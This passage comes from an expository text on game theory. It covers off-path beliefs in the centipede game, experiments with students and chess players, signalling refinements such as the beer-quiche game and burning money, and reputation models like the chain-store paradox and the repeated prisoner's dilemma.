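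The disagreement is entirely over one counterfactual, whether Bruce would still expect Rita to pass on turn 3 if she passed on turn 1. Halpern's model makes this explicit by separating what a player believes from what the player would believe if play reached a given point, and both theorems follow from it.

The answer depends on how one person's mistakes are related. Bruce should stop if he thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that Rita would stop on turn 3. If her mistakes are rare and independent, like slips of the finger, a mistake on turn 1 is no evidence of another on turn 3, and he should pass. If her mistake shows that she misunderstands the game, he should probably stop. Rita makes no mistakes in the situation described, so he can't learn from her behaviour which kind she would make. As with the unknown ratio k in the example of the reciprocator and the opportunist, the model doesn't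 specify a number that determines someone's best choice.

Stalnaker seems right that rationality alone does not require Bruce to keep his old expectation. In predicting play, Aumann's reading has the same effect as assuming that a mistake now is no evidence of a mistake later, which is plausible for typing errors but not for muddled players. But Stalnaker's Bruce also makes an assumption when he keeps the belief that Rita knew he would stop and gives up the belief that she is rational. He could instead suppose that she passed because she expected him to pass, in which case she was being sensible and would pass again on turn 3.

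### Holding on to the belief in rationality

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) turned this preference for a sensible explanation into a formal condition called strong belief in rationality. A player strongly believes that another is rational if she keeps believing it as long as some rational plan fits the moves she has seen.

In the game with equal payoffs, strong belief removes Stalnaker's counterexample. Passing on turn 1 fits a rational plan in which Rita expects Bruce to pass and intends to pass again. Bruce should therefore still consider her rational and expect her to pass on turn 3, so he should pass on turn 2.

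In the centipede game, the condition leads to the same outcome as backward induction, but the reasoning includes an explanation of the surprising pass:

1. A rational Bruce takes on turn 4.
2. A rational Rita who continues to believe that Bruce is rational takes on turn 3.
3. If Rita passes on turn 1, Bruce looks for a plan that fits both her rationality and her belief in his. He finds one: she sees more than a 1/7 chance that he will pass on turn 2, and she intends to take on turn 3. Since he expects her to carry out this plan, he takes on turn 2.
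4. If Rita can follow Bruce's reasoning, she takes on turn 1.

After a pass, Bruce stops believing that Rita has reasoned all the way to the last of these steps, but he still considers her rational. He regards her as an opportunist who has misjudged him, so he expects her to take on turn 3 and takes on turn 2 himself. He would expect and do the same if he thought the pass was a slip of the finger. Which of these explanations he believes affects his view of Rita but not his move. It would affect his move if he thought she was generous and might pass again.

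The solution that corresponds to strong belief has the same outcome as backward induction in any game where everyone sees all earlier moves and there are no relevant ties. Battigalli proved this in 1997, and Catonini derives it as a corollary. The two solutions may still differ in what players would do in situations that never arise.

Bruce's explanation also depends on which beliefs he can attribute to Rita. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, study how the predictions vary when the context rules some beliefs out. For example, suppose everyone takes it for granted that Rita is sure Bruce would take on turn 2. Then no rational plan of hers includes a pass on turn 1, so she would still take. But if she did pass, strong belief in her rationality would no longer restrict what Bruce thinks.

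So strong belief fills the gap by adding assumptions about how people revise their beliefs, which is how Battigalli and Siniscalchi present it. This principle is attractive when players have thought carefully about the game, but less so when someone has good reason to expect confusion, because it requires Bruce to prefer an elaborate rational explanation to a simple mistake whenever the rational one is available.

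Bonanno (2013), in *A dynamic epistemic characterization of backward induction without counterfactuals*, tries to do without beliefs about situations that never arise by judging a choice only by the beliefs the player has when making it. His model pairs each complete course of play with a point in time, and at each point the player to move has beliefs about what will happen after every available action. The model needs no account of how Bruce would revise his beliefs on a turn he never reaches. But Rita still needs a belief about how Bruce would respond if she passed, which she may never do. The model treats this disputed counterfactual as an ordinary prediction, which can be right or wrong only if she passes.

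### Experiments with students

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had students at Caltech and Pasadena City College play for real money over a computer network. Each first mover met each second mover exactly once, so nobody could use what they had learned about a particular opponent. EconPort's *The Centipede Game* reports that the first player took at once in 7% of four-turn games and 1% of six-turn games. When the payoffs were higher, the first player did so in 15% of games. According to Engineering & Science, only one of the 138 subjects took at every opportunity, although games tended to end sooner as a session went on.

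McKelvey and Palfrey explained the passing by proposing that players suspected a few of their opponents of being altruists, who pass to make the pots grow. To see how a few altruists could have a large effect, we can suppose that only Rita's type is in doubt and that 5% of first movers are altruists who always pass. If every selfish Rita took on turn 1, Bruce would know from a pass that she was an altruist, and he would pass too. But then a selfish Rita would do better to pass and take $1.60 on turn 3. If every selfish Rita passed, Bruce would see only a 5% chance that she was an altruist, which is below 1/7, so he would take, and a selfish Rita would regret passing.

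In equilibrium, just under a third of selfish Ritas pass, so 35% of all Ritas do, and a pass raises the probability that Rita is an altruist from 5% to exactly 1/7. Bruce is then indifferent between taking and passing, and he passes just often enough to make selfish Ritas indifferent too. This 35% is still far below the rate in the experiment, but McKelvey and Palfrey's own model also allowed for random errors.

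They then tested the altruism explanation with Mark Fey in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, published in 1996. The pots now started equal, and each pass moved a quarter of one pot into the other, so the total never grew. Neither an altruist nor someone who cares about fairness has a reason to pass in this game, but more than half the games still went beyond the first move. The researchers then used a model in which players sometimes make mistakes, make costly ones less often, and know that others make them too. Engineering & Science reports that this model fitted both sets of experiments without assuming any altruists.

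### Experiments with chess players

If people pass because they make mistakes or expect others to make them, expert players who know they are facing other experts should take much sooner. *Field Centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) tested this with highly ranked chess players. In the six-move version, the first player could take $4 and leave the other player $1, and if nobody took, the players received $256 and $64. The first player took at once in 69% of games, and in every game where that player was a Grandmaster.

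They also had students and chess players each play ten games in a laboratory. Chess players facing each other quickly converged on taking at the first move, while students facing each other did not. The backward-induction outcome was ten times as frequent when students faced chess players as when they faced other students. The students' skill had not changed, so the increase suggests that people respond to what they believe about their opponent.

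Levitt and colleagues, whose working paper was published in 2011, found almost the opposite. They recruited 206 players at two American chess tournaments in 2008, used the same payoffs, and tried to follow the earlier field experiment closely. The first player took at once in 3.9% of games. None of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first did so, whereas all 26 Grandmasters who moved first in the earlier study had.

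The same players took part in a race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. Backward induction shows that the second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. Beliefs about the opponent don't matter, and neither does generosity, because one player's gain is the other's loss. In 57% of pairs, someone found the solution at the first possible point. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, where the key totals are 1, 12, 23 and so on, this happened in only 13% of pairs.

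Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. Overall, Levitt and colleagues found no systematic relationship between skill in the races and taking early in the centipede game. First movers who passed earned an average of $44.85, compared with $4 for taking at once. Given how their opponents played, passing was the better choice on every turn except the last.

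Nobody has fully explained why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently. Levitt and colleagues note that tournament players often cooperate, for instance by agreeing to a draw or sharing prize money, and one Grandmaster told them that he would continue because he could trust his opponent as a friend. Players' expectations may have differed between the tournaments, but this doesn't show that the Grandmasters who took at once were right. Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a teaching page, tabulates the first study's data. Eleven players with the next two titles below Grandmaster moved first and passed. Eight of their opponents took immediately, and the other three games ended with the first player taking $16. The eleven players averaged $5.82, more than the $4 they could have had by taking at once, though eleven games are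 far too few to settle the matter.

### What a real pass shows

A pass on the last turn is good evidence about a player's type, because the opponent has no move left and so no belief about the opponent can justify it. In the experiment by Levitt and colleagues, 37% of players who reached that turn passed, giving up $64 for certain, so they were probably generous, repaying an earlier kindness, or confused. An early pass is much weaker evidence, since altruists, confused players and shrewd opportunists may all make it. A pass is also poor evidence that a player can't reason backward, since ten perfect players passed.

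These results count against using backward induction to predict what people do in centipede games, but they don't decide between Aumann, Stalnaker and their critics. Aumann's theorem applies only if rationality is common knowledge, and the experiments suggest that it was not. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, asked subjects for their beliefs during play. Subjects were less likely to maximize their own payoffs, and less likely to expect their opponents to maximize theirs, when passing made the total grow than when the total was constant.

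Passes were also common in these experiments, so a second mover who knew how people play could learn from them by Bayes' rule, without dividing 0 by 0. To observe the disputed belief, an experimenter would need second movers who were certain the first player would take and then saw her pass. Their reactions would show how people revise their beliefs after such a surprise, but not whether reason requires them to do so in that way.

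## Signals that nobody sends

When Rita passes in the centipede game, Bruce has to guess whether she is generous, shrewd or confused. Signalling games give the observer more information. The sender knows her own type and makes a choice, which the receiver sees before he responds. If she makes a choice that he gave probability 0, he can ask which types stood to gain from it. In this kind of reasoning, called forward induction, the observer treats an unexpected move as deliberate and infers from it what the mover is like or plans to do next.

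### Beer or quiche for breakfast

The standard example comes from In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). Player A is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. She has beer or quiche for breakfast while player B watches, and B then decides whether to fight her. Strong players prefer beer and weak players prefer quiche. A gets 1 point for having her favourite breakfast and 2 points for avoiding a fight:

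| | B leaves A alone | B fights A |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong, beer** | 3 | 1 |
| **Strong, quiche** | 2 | 0 |
| **Weak, beer** | 2 | 0 |
| **Weak, quiche** | 3 | 1 |

B gets 1 for fighting a weak player or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. So he fights if he thinks A is more likely to be weak than strong.

The two types can't each have their favourite breakfast in equilibrium, because B would then fight anyone who ate quiche, and a weak player would get 2 from drinking beer instead of 1 from eating quiche. In every equilibrium of this game, both types have the same breakfast, so B learns nothing from it and leaves A alone.

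If both types have beer, strong players get 3 and weak players get 2. A weak player could get 3 by eating quiche if B left quiche eaters alone, so this equilibrium holds only if B would fight a quiche eater at least half the time.

Now suppose both types have quiche. Weak players get 3 and strong players get 2. This time a strong player could get 3 by drinking beer, so B must be prepared to fight a beer drinker at least half the time.

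B is willing to fight only if he thinks the person with the unexpected breakfast is weak with probability at least 1/2. Bayes' rule gives 0/0 here, as it did for the reciprocator and the opportunist. If weak players choose the unexpected breakfast by mistake k times as often as strong players do, the probability that the chooser is weak is 0.1k / (0.1k + 0.9), which is at least 1/2 when k is at least 9. This condition is the same in both equilibria, and sequential equilibrium allows both, although it is much odder for B to think that beer drinkers are weak.

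### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps proposed a test, the intuitive criterion, that separates the two equilibria. *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (Banks, Camerer and Porter, 1990) defines it by comparing each sender type's equilibrium payoff with the most that type could get from a message nobody sends, provided the receiver's response is optimal under some belief about the sender's type. If that maximum is lower than the equilibrium payoff, the receiver must give that type probability 0 after the message. An equilibrium fails the test if it depends on a belief that breaks this rule.

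For the equilibrium in which everyone eats quiche, the test goes as follows:

1. A weak player gets 3 in equilibrium. Beer would bring her at most 2, so she could not gain by drinking it.
2. A strong player gets 2 in equilibrium. Beer would bring her 3 if B then left her alone, so she could gain.
3. B must therefore conclude that a beer drinker is strong, and he leaves her alone.
4. A strong player who expects this drinks beer, so the equilibrium fails.

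If everyone drinks beer, a strong player gets 3 and could get at most 2 from quiche, while a weak player gets 2 and could get 3 from quiche. B must therefore conclude that a quiche eater is weak, so he fights her, and she ends up with 1. Neither type wants to deviate, so the equilibrium passes.

So the criterion derives the missing belief from the payoffs, without data on mistakes. It assumes that a player who does something unexpected thinks it can get her more than she would have got otherwise.

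### If the breakfast was a mistake

B could instead think that A picked up the wrong plate. If both types make this mistake equally often, k is 1 and A is strong with probability 0.9 after an unexpected breakfast, so B leaves her alone. In the equilibrium where everyone means to eat quiche, strong players would then order beer on purpose because it is safe. This would make beer even better evidence of strength, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

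In the equilibrium where everyone means to drink beer, weak players would notice that quiche is safe and start switching to it. As more of them switch, a quiche eater becomes more likely to be weak. If one player in a thousand eats quiche by mistake, the switching stops once 0.9% of weak players eat quiche. Half of all quiche eaters are then weak, and B can fight them half the time. At that rate weak players no longer gain by switching, so the equilibrium survives almost unchanged.

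Equal error rates therefore lead to the same equilibrium as the intuitive criterion, but unequal rates may not. If weak players make errors ten times as often as strong ones, a beer drinker is more likely to be weak than strong, and the equilibrium with quiche holds. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens avoided choosing a rate by requiring an equilibrium to survive every pattern of small errors, with at most a slight adjustment like the one above. They called this stability and proved that every finite game has a stable equilibrium. As Banks and colleagues explain, every stable equilibrium of a signalling game satisfies the intuitive criterion, so the criterion never rules out all the equilibria of such a game.

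### The Stiglitz objection

Economists credit Joseph Stiglitz with an objection to the intuitive criterion. If drinking beer would prove that a player is strong, every strong player should drink it. But then anyone who eats quiche must be weak, and B should fight her. A weak player can therefore no longer count on a payoff of 3 from eating quiche, and that payoff was the reason for thinking she would never drink beer.

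In the beer-quiche game, the objection weakens the argument more than the conclusion. A weak player who expects a fight if she chooses quiche gets 1 from quiche and 2 from beer, so she switches to beer as well. A beer drinker is then strong with probability 0.9, so B still does not fight, and both types drink beer, which is the equilibrium that the criterion selected.

The objection has more force in Michael Spence's model of education, in which workers study only to show employers that they are able. *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) describes a simple version. An able worker is worth 2 to a firm and a less able one is worth 1. Firms pay what they expect a worker to be worth. An amount b of education costs a less able worker b and an able worker b/2.

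Suppose 90% of workers are able and nobody studies, so everyone earns 1.9. If 0.15 units of education convinced firms that a worker was able, a less able worker who got it would end up with 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, and an able worker with 2 − 0.075 = 1.925. Only an able worker could gain, so by the intuitive criterion firms should take this education as proof of ability, and the equilibrium in which nobody studies fails.

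But if all able workers bought 0.15 units, firms would pay uneducated workers only 1. Less able workers would then buy the education too, since it would leave them with 1.85 instead of 1. The wage of educated workers would fall back to 1.9, leaving able workers with 1.825, less than they had when nobody studied. In the only equilibrium that passes the criterion, able workers buy a full unit of education and end up with even less, 1.5, while the others get 1.

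Defenders of the criterion can reply that it tests a settled expectation. If firms expect nobody to study, one worker's diploma doesn't change what they think of workers without one, so 1.9 is the right benchmark for her, whatever her type. If many workers start studying at once, the equilibrium has already broken down, as the criterion predicted. This reply works if a worker can act before anyone else follows, but it works less well if firms and workers have all thought the argument through, because firms would then also know what to conclude from a missing diploma.

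Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list three other theories that try not to rely on this inference. They instead make assumptions about how people get evidence. The first assumes that the receiver observes signals with some noise, so no observation has probability 0. The second makes signals costly to observe, so a receiver who expects everyone to send the same signal has little reason to look, and a threat to punish an unusual signal loses its force. The third models how players learn and derives the meaning of an unusual signal from that process.

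### Burning money

Forward induction can also apply to a player's plans. Two friends want to spend the evening together but can't communicate. She prefers a concert and he prefers a football match (her payoff comes first):

| | He goes to the concert | He goes to the match |
|---|---|---|
| **She goes to the concert** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **She goes to the match** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes. Meeting at the concert and meeting at the match are both equilibria, and nothing in the payoffs favours one over the other. Now suppose that before they choose, she can burn 1 unit of her own payoff while he watches. The burning changes nothing else, but forward induction now leads to a definite result:

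1. If she burns and goes to the match, she gets at most 0. Without burning, she could secure an average of 0.75 by going to the concert with probability 1/4, whatever he did. So burning makes sense only if she plans to go to the concert.
2. If he sees her burn, he therefore goes to the concert, and she gets 3 − 1 = 2.
3. If she doesn't burn, she has passed up a sure 2. Going to the match would bring her at most 1, so she must be planning to go to the concert and expecting 3.
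4. He therefore goes to the concert if she doesn't burn. She gets 3 and has no reason to burn anything.

She never burns money, but having the option gets her the outcome she prefers. Eric van Damme published a similar example in 1989, and Ben-Porath and Dekel independently proved a general result. Suppose only one player can burn money, and she can do so in small enough steps. Suppose also that one outcome is better for her than any other, and that the other player would do worse by deviating from it. Then repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies (those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse) leaves only that outcome.

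If the friends got 90 each at the concert and 72 each at the match, the argument would fail for any single amount she could burn. She could secure 40 without burning, so a burn would reveal her plan only if it cost at least 32. But a burn that cost more than 18 would leave her, even at the concert, with less than the 72 she could get at the match, and not burning would then reveal nothing. The argument works again if she can choose among several amounts.

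He might also take a burn for an accident. Suppose the friends usually meet at the match, and he thinks that after an accidental loss she would go there as usual. If he thinks the burn was an accident with probability a, going to the concert is worth 1 − a to him and going to the match is worth 3a, so he goes to the concert only if a is below 1/4. If a is above 1/4, burning can't help her, so she doesn't burn and gets 1 at the match. If a is below 1/4, he has reason to follow the argument to the end, and she gets 3 at the concert. She burns nothing in either case, yet her payoff differs by 2 depending on how likely he would think it that a burn was accidental.

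Even if he rules out accidents, the argument weakens its own first step. A player who follows it to the end knows she can get 3 without burning. If she burned anyway, he might decide that she was irrational, and would then have no reason to expect her at the concert. Strong belief in rationality, the condition Battigalli and Siniscalchi applied to surprising moves, repairs this step. Under it, he looks for a rational plan that includes burning and finds one in which she doubted he would understand what not burning meant.

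### When the other player can burn too

Ben-Porath and Dekel consider their result fragile because the other player can object. They discuss a game from Kohlberg and Mertens in which player 1 can take 2 for certain or play a battle of the sexes that pays 5 to the favoured player and 1 to the other. If she turns down the 2, she must be aiming for 5, since the other equilibrium pays her 1, so player 2 should give way and she gets 5.

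But suppose player 2 can burn 2 units after player 1 turns down the safe payoff. By the same kind of argument, burning would show that he was aiming for his own 5, and so would choosing not to burn. Player 1 would end up with 1, so she takes the safe 2 at the start. Player 2's option to burn stops her from playing, even though he never gets the chance to use it. If both players can burn in turn before a battle of the sexes, the last one to have the option gets the better outcome.

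This kind of reply doesn't work against evidence of a player's type. B can't make a strong player weak by burning money after her breakfast, but he can give her a reason to change her plans for the evening. Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude that players can often signal their type, but that signalling their future actions is problematic. They also cite Ariel Rubinstein's observation that people don't regard burning money as relevant to the game.

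### Experiments with signals

Banks and colleagues tested several rules for choosing between equilibria in 13 laboratory sessions. They first reported the results in a 1990 working paper and published them in a journal in 1994. The subjects were students at three American universities and technical staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Each sender learned which of two equally likely types they were, then chose one of three messages. The receiver saw the message and chose one of three actions. The computer paired subjects anonymously and at random each period, and most games lasted ten periods.

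One game had the same structure as beer and quiche. Each type got 3 in the equilibrium that suited it and 2 in the other, and only one of the equilibria passed the intuitive criterion. The results moved toward that one:

| | Passes the criterion | Fails the criterion | Neither equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Periods 1–5** | 53% | 13% | 34% |
| **Periods 6–10** | 68% | 3% | 29% |

The senders' choices suggest an explanation for this result that doesn't depend on the criterion. In the later periods, 90% of the type that did better in the intuitive equilibrium sent that equilibrium's message, compared with 50% of the other type. The message therefore carried information, which it does not in either equilibrium, and receivers could learn from experience how to respond, without a theory of messages that nobody sends. Banks and colleagues note that Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt had also found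 that senders' choices varied with their type when they tested the beer-quiche game itself.

People could reach the beer equilibrium through experience alone, without drawing any conclusion from an unexpected breakfast. At first everyone has their favourite breakfast. B learns that quiche eaters are weak and fights them, so weak players switch to beer.

With different payoffs, the same process could lead to an equilibrium that the criterion rejects. Brandts and Holt (1993) varied the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria, and found that subjects reached the less refined equilibrium more often under some payoffs and the more refined one more often under others. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* compares Brandts and Holt's account of how beliefs form with a more general model of learning. The account correctly predicted the direction in which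 players switched strategies, but not how fast they switched.

Results from the other games in the experiments by Banks and colleagues are also evidence against a general habit of forward induction. In one game, both equilibria passed the intuitive criterion, but players reached one or the other in only 53% of the later periods. In another, players reached the equilibrium that passed a stricter test 20% of the time and the other equilibrium 43% of the time. Senders tended to choose the message of whichever equilibrium paid their own type more.

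The education example suggests that the criterion should predict especially badly when it rejects an equilibrium that everyone prefers. *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* reports experiments in which firms knew more than investors about their own value and could buy a wasteful signal. The principle behind the criterion did often predict badly when another equilibrium was better for everyone. Investors based their bids mainly on what they had learned from firms' earlier signals.

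### Experiments with sacrifices

Turning down a safe payoff is a simpler signal than leaving money unburned, because the receiver sees the sacrifice. But Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, found that forward induction did poorly when it conflicted with a more obvious and less risky equilibrium, which fitted their subjects' behaviour much better.

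Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested burning money in 2005. The player with the option to burn did substantially better when subjects saw the game as a sequence of moves, but had no advantage when they saw it as a single table of payoffs. Subjects burned money only about 6% of the time, which fits the prediction that nobody burns. But the advantage seems to have come from moving first, because first movers gained a similar one when they had nothing to burn and their first choice was between two identical games.

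A later experiment with 96 students in Wrocław, Poland, separated deliberate sacrifices from accidental ones. The first mover could choose a version of the game that paid her one point less whatever happened. In a control group, she pressed one of two keys without knowing which would lose her the point. When the choice was deliberate, she burned the point 37.5% of the time. After burning it, she claimed the larger prize more often, and the second mover gave way more often. An accidental burn had almost no effect on either player. Eye-tracking showed that second movers checked for a burn in 62.5% of rounds when the choice was deliberate and in 14.1% when it was accidental.

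So these subjects treated an intentional sacrifice as evidence of a plan. They responded much less to the absence of a sacrifice, and the theory depends on that response. After a deliberate decision not to burn, the pair reached the first mover's preferred outcome in only 11.7% of rounds, compared with 7.9% in the control group when the key she pressed happened to spare her the point. They reached the outcome that favoured her opponent in 50% of rounds, compared with 41.5% in earlier rounds, before anyone had the option to burn. The order of the rounds may explain this difference, but second movers may also have taken her decision not to burn as a sign that she would settle for less.

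An unsent signal may be easier to interpret when both players want the same thing. *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (2016) reports experiments with the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if both take a risk, but each has a safer option. Subjects sent far fewer messages when charged even a small fee, yet they could still coordinate on the best outcome about as often as when messages were free. Some versions of forward induction predict this. But a silent player in a stag hunt only has to convince her partner that she expects the outcome they both prefer, whereas in a battle of the sexes she has to convince him to accept the outcome he likes less.

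## Repeated games in which a few players are committed types

In the one-shot entry game, the entrant can use only the incumbent's payoffs to predict whether there will be a price war. When an incumbent meets one entrant after another, later entrants can also consult its record. But they can learn something from it only if they thought beforehand that incumbents might differ. Models of reputation therefore assume a small probability that a player is a committed type, which follows one fixed rule regardless of immediate gain.

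### The chain-store paradox

Selten showed in 1978 what happens without this assumption. Suppose a chain store has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local firm decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. Each town is a version of the entry game, with these payoffs:

| | Entrant gets | Chain store gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 0 | 2 |
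| **Entrant comes in, store shares** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Entrant comes in, store fights** | −1/2 | −1 |

Backward induction implies that the store never fights. In the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the store shares the market and the entrant comes in. A price war in the town before couldn't change that, so the store shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The store gets 0 in each of the 20 towns, when it could have had a total of up to 40. A price war costs it 1 and a town without a competitor is worth 2, so fighting the first few entrants would be profitable if it deterred the rest.

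Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that in this argument, even if the store has fought all of the first 15 entrants, the sixteenth still expects it to share the market. The model gives those price wars probability 0 and allows only one type of store, so the entrant learns nothing from them.

### A one-in-ten chance of a tough store

In a companion paper, *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) made the entrants slightly unsure of the store's payoffs. Suppose the entrants think there is a 0.1 chance that the store is tough, meaning it gets 0 from fighting and −1 from sharing. An ordinary store has the payoffs in the table. Only the store knows which type it is.

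In the equilibrium they found, an entrant with n towns left (counting its own) stays out if it thinks the store is tough with probability above bⁿ, and comes in if the probability is below bⁿ. Here b is what an entrant gains from a shared market. When b is 1/2, the thresholds are:

| Towns left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | 0.03125 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

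The prior of 0.1 is above the threshold with four towns left and below it with three. So the first 17 entrants stay out, and an ordinary store expects a total of 34 instead of 0.

The thresholds come from working backward from the last entrant, which plays the one-shot entry game and so has a threshold of 1/2. Against earlier entrants, an ordinary store may fight to look tough, but if it always fought, a price war would be no evidence of toughness. So it fights just often enough to raise the next entrant's estimate to that entrant's threshold.

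With three towns left, an ordinary store fights with probability 1/3. The entrant therefore faces a price war with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, and enters. If the store fights, the probability that it is tough rises to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, the threshold for the next entrant. With four towns left, an ordinary store would fight with probability 7/9, so the entrant would face a price war with probability 0.8 and would stay out. With five or more left, an ordinary store would fight for certain.

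Even a slight doubt about the store's type can deter entry. If the entrants think only one store in a thousand is tough, they still stay out until nine towns are left. Halving that proportion exposes about one more town to entry. Milgrom and Roberts modelled the doubt differently, as a small probability that the store follows a simple rule such as always fighting. As that probability shrinks to 0, so does the probability of a price war, but the probability that the threat deters entry does not.

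Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that the store can deter entry by fighting even if every entrant knows its payoffs are ordinary, as long as the entrants aren't sure that the others know it. The store can then fight early entrants to influence what later ones believe about each other's beliefs.

### What sharing would show

Adding a committed type doesn't remove every action of probability zero from the model. With five or more towns left, entry has probability 0. Sharing after entry also has probability 0, because both types would fight. If an entrant came in anyway and the store shared, Bayes' rule would give 0/0. Kreps and Wilson stipulate that everyone would then be certain the store was ordinary. They describe this choice as "somewhat arbitrary" but "not wholly capricious".

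In the example, the equilibrium also works if sharing lowers the probability that a store is tough below 1/16. It fails if the probability stays at 0.1, as it would if both types made mistakes equally often, because an ordinary store could then avoid a price war without losing its reputation. In terms of the ratio k from the first section, ordinary stores would have to share by mistake more than 5/3 times as often as tough ones.

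But if challengers believed that sharing reveals nothing, ordinary stores would share whenever someone challenged them, while tough stores would still fight. Sharing would then be evidence that a store is ordinary, which contradicts the belief.

Kreps and Wilson's own justification is that a tough store has more reason to fight than an ordinary one. They call beliefs plausible if replacing some acts of sharing with price wars never makes the store look less tough. Suppose two towns are left and the store is tough with probability 2/3. This condition rules out a sequential equilibrium in which both types share the first town because a price war there would lead the last entrant to lower its estimate of the probability that the store is tough to 1/4. That estimate would require ordinary stores to fight by mistake six times as often as tough ones, although only tough ones gain by fighting.

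If beliefs are plausible, every sequential equilibrium leads to the same play on the equilibrium path, unless the prior exactly equals one of the thresholds. Plausibility is a modest assumption compared with forward induction. It specifies only which of two surprises should make the store look tougher, not what an entrant should believe after either one.

### A partner who might play tit-for-tat

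A small chance of a committed type can also sustain cooperation. Suppose Ruth and Colin play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section 1,000 times. Both know when the game will end, so by backward induction they defect in every round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept this setup but assumed Colin thinks there is a small probability p that Ruth can only play tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

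Relative to mutual defection, mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round to each player, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Suppose Ruth is an ordinary player, p is 0.1, 100 rounds are left and Colin has just cooperated.

1. If Ruth defects now, Colin knows that she isn't a tit-for-tat player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect until the end. She gets at most 2.
2. Colin can cooperate until Ruth defects and then defect for the rest of the game. With n rounds left, this is worth at least 0.1n − 1 to him, because he gets n if she plays tit-for-tat and loses at most 1 otherwise. His equilibrium strategy must do at least as well.
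3. If Ruth imitates tit-for-tat, her total is never more than 3 below Colin's, since she copies each of his defections a round later. So she shares in whatever he gains.
4. Allowing for the worst case at each step, she gets at least 3.8 by cooperating now, so she cooperates.

The same reasoning applies whenever more than 82 rounds are left. Kreps and colleagues prove that in every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. If T is the lone defector's payoff and S the lone cooperator's, nobody defects while more than

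1 + (2T − 4S + 2p) / p

rounds remain, provided no other sequential equilibrium would be better for one player without being worse for the other. Here the formula reduces to 3 + 8/p, which is 83 rounds when p is 0.1 and 803 when p is 0.01. So with p at 0.1, Ruth and Colin cooperate for at least the first 917 of their 1,000 rounds. The limit is loose, and they may cooperate for much longer.

A defection by Ruth in those early rounds has probability 0, but Colin could conclude from it, without any extra assumption, that she is an ordinary player, because a tit-for-tat player cannot defect against someone who has just cooperated. A tough store, by contrast, could share a market and merely dislikes doing so. If tit-for-tat players could also make mistakes, the model would need an error ratio again.

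As with the chain store, a player can be unsure what another player knows. Colin may know that Ruth is ordinary while she isn't sure that he knows. She then plays tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive him, and he pretends to be deceived because he gains from it too.

### How often opponents can be surprised

The argument for the chain store doesn't require solving for the whole equilibrium. An entrant comes in only if it believes the probability of a price war is at most 1/2. If the store then fights, the probability that it is tough at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. Starting from 0.1, three price wars raise this probability to at least 0.8, and a fourth would raise it above 1, which is impossible. So a store that always fights will have to fight at most three times, however many towns there are.

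Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, turned this into a general theorem about one long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom cares only about the current round. The opponents give a positive prior probability p to a type that always takes the Stackelberg action, the one to which the long-lived player would most like to commit. Suppose each opponent would respond as the long-lived player wants whenever they expect that action with probability above r. Then a long-lived player who always takes it can surprise them at most log p / log r times. If p is 0.1 and r is 1/2, the limit is 3.3, so there can again be at most three surprises.

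A few bad rounds hardly matter to a patient player. If the chain store has infinitely many towns ahead and values each at 99% of the one before, always fighting brings it an average of at least 1.91 per town, close to the 2 it gets when entrants stay out. It can't do worse than this in any equilibrium, because it can always choose to fight every entrant. Manea notes in *Reputation* that without committed types, a wide range of lower payoffs would also be possible. The guarantee depends on patience, which *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) describes as crucial to the result.

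The theorem avoids the problem of off-path beliefs because a committed type might fight every entrant. A long series of price wars therefore has positive probability, and Bayes' rule applies to all of it. The theorem doesn't depend on what an entrant would believe if the store shared the market.

Levine and Fudenberg warn that the result needs modification when players move in turn, because opponents may be unable to tell two strategies apart. For example, suppose customers gain 1 from a good product, lose 1 from a bad one, and see the quality only after buying. They think 10% of sellers always supply good products and expect the rest to supply bad ones, so nobody buys. A seller who would always supply good products therefore never gets the chance to show it. This is an equilibrium in which customers stay away because of what they believe ordinary sellers would do after a sale, even though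 no sale ever happens.

The guarantee also holds only if opponents have no reputation of their own. Kreps and Wilson studied a store that meets the same firm in every round, which might be a type that always enters. Each side then has a reason to keep fighting, hoping that the other is ordinary and will give in first. Ordinary players on both sides choose at random when to stop, and some of their price wars actually happen.

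### Strangers who see part of each other's record

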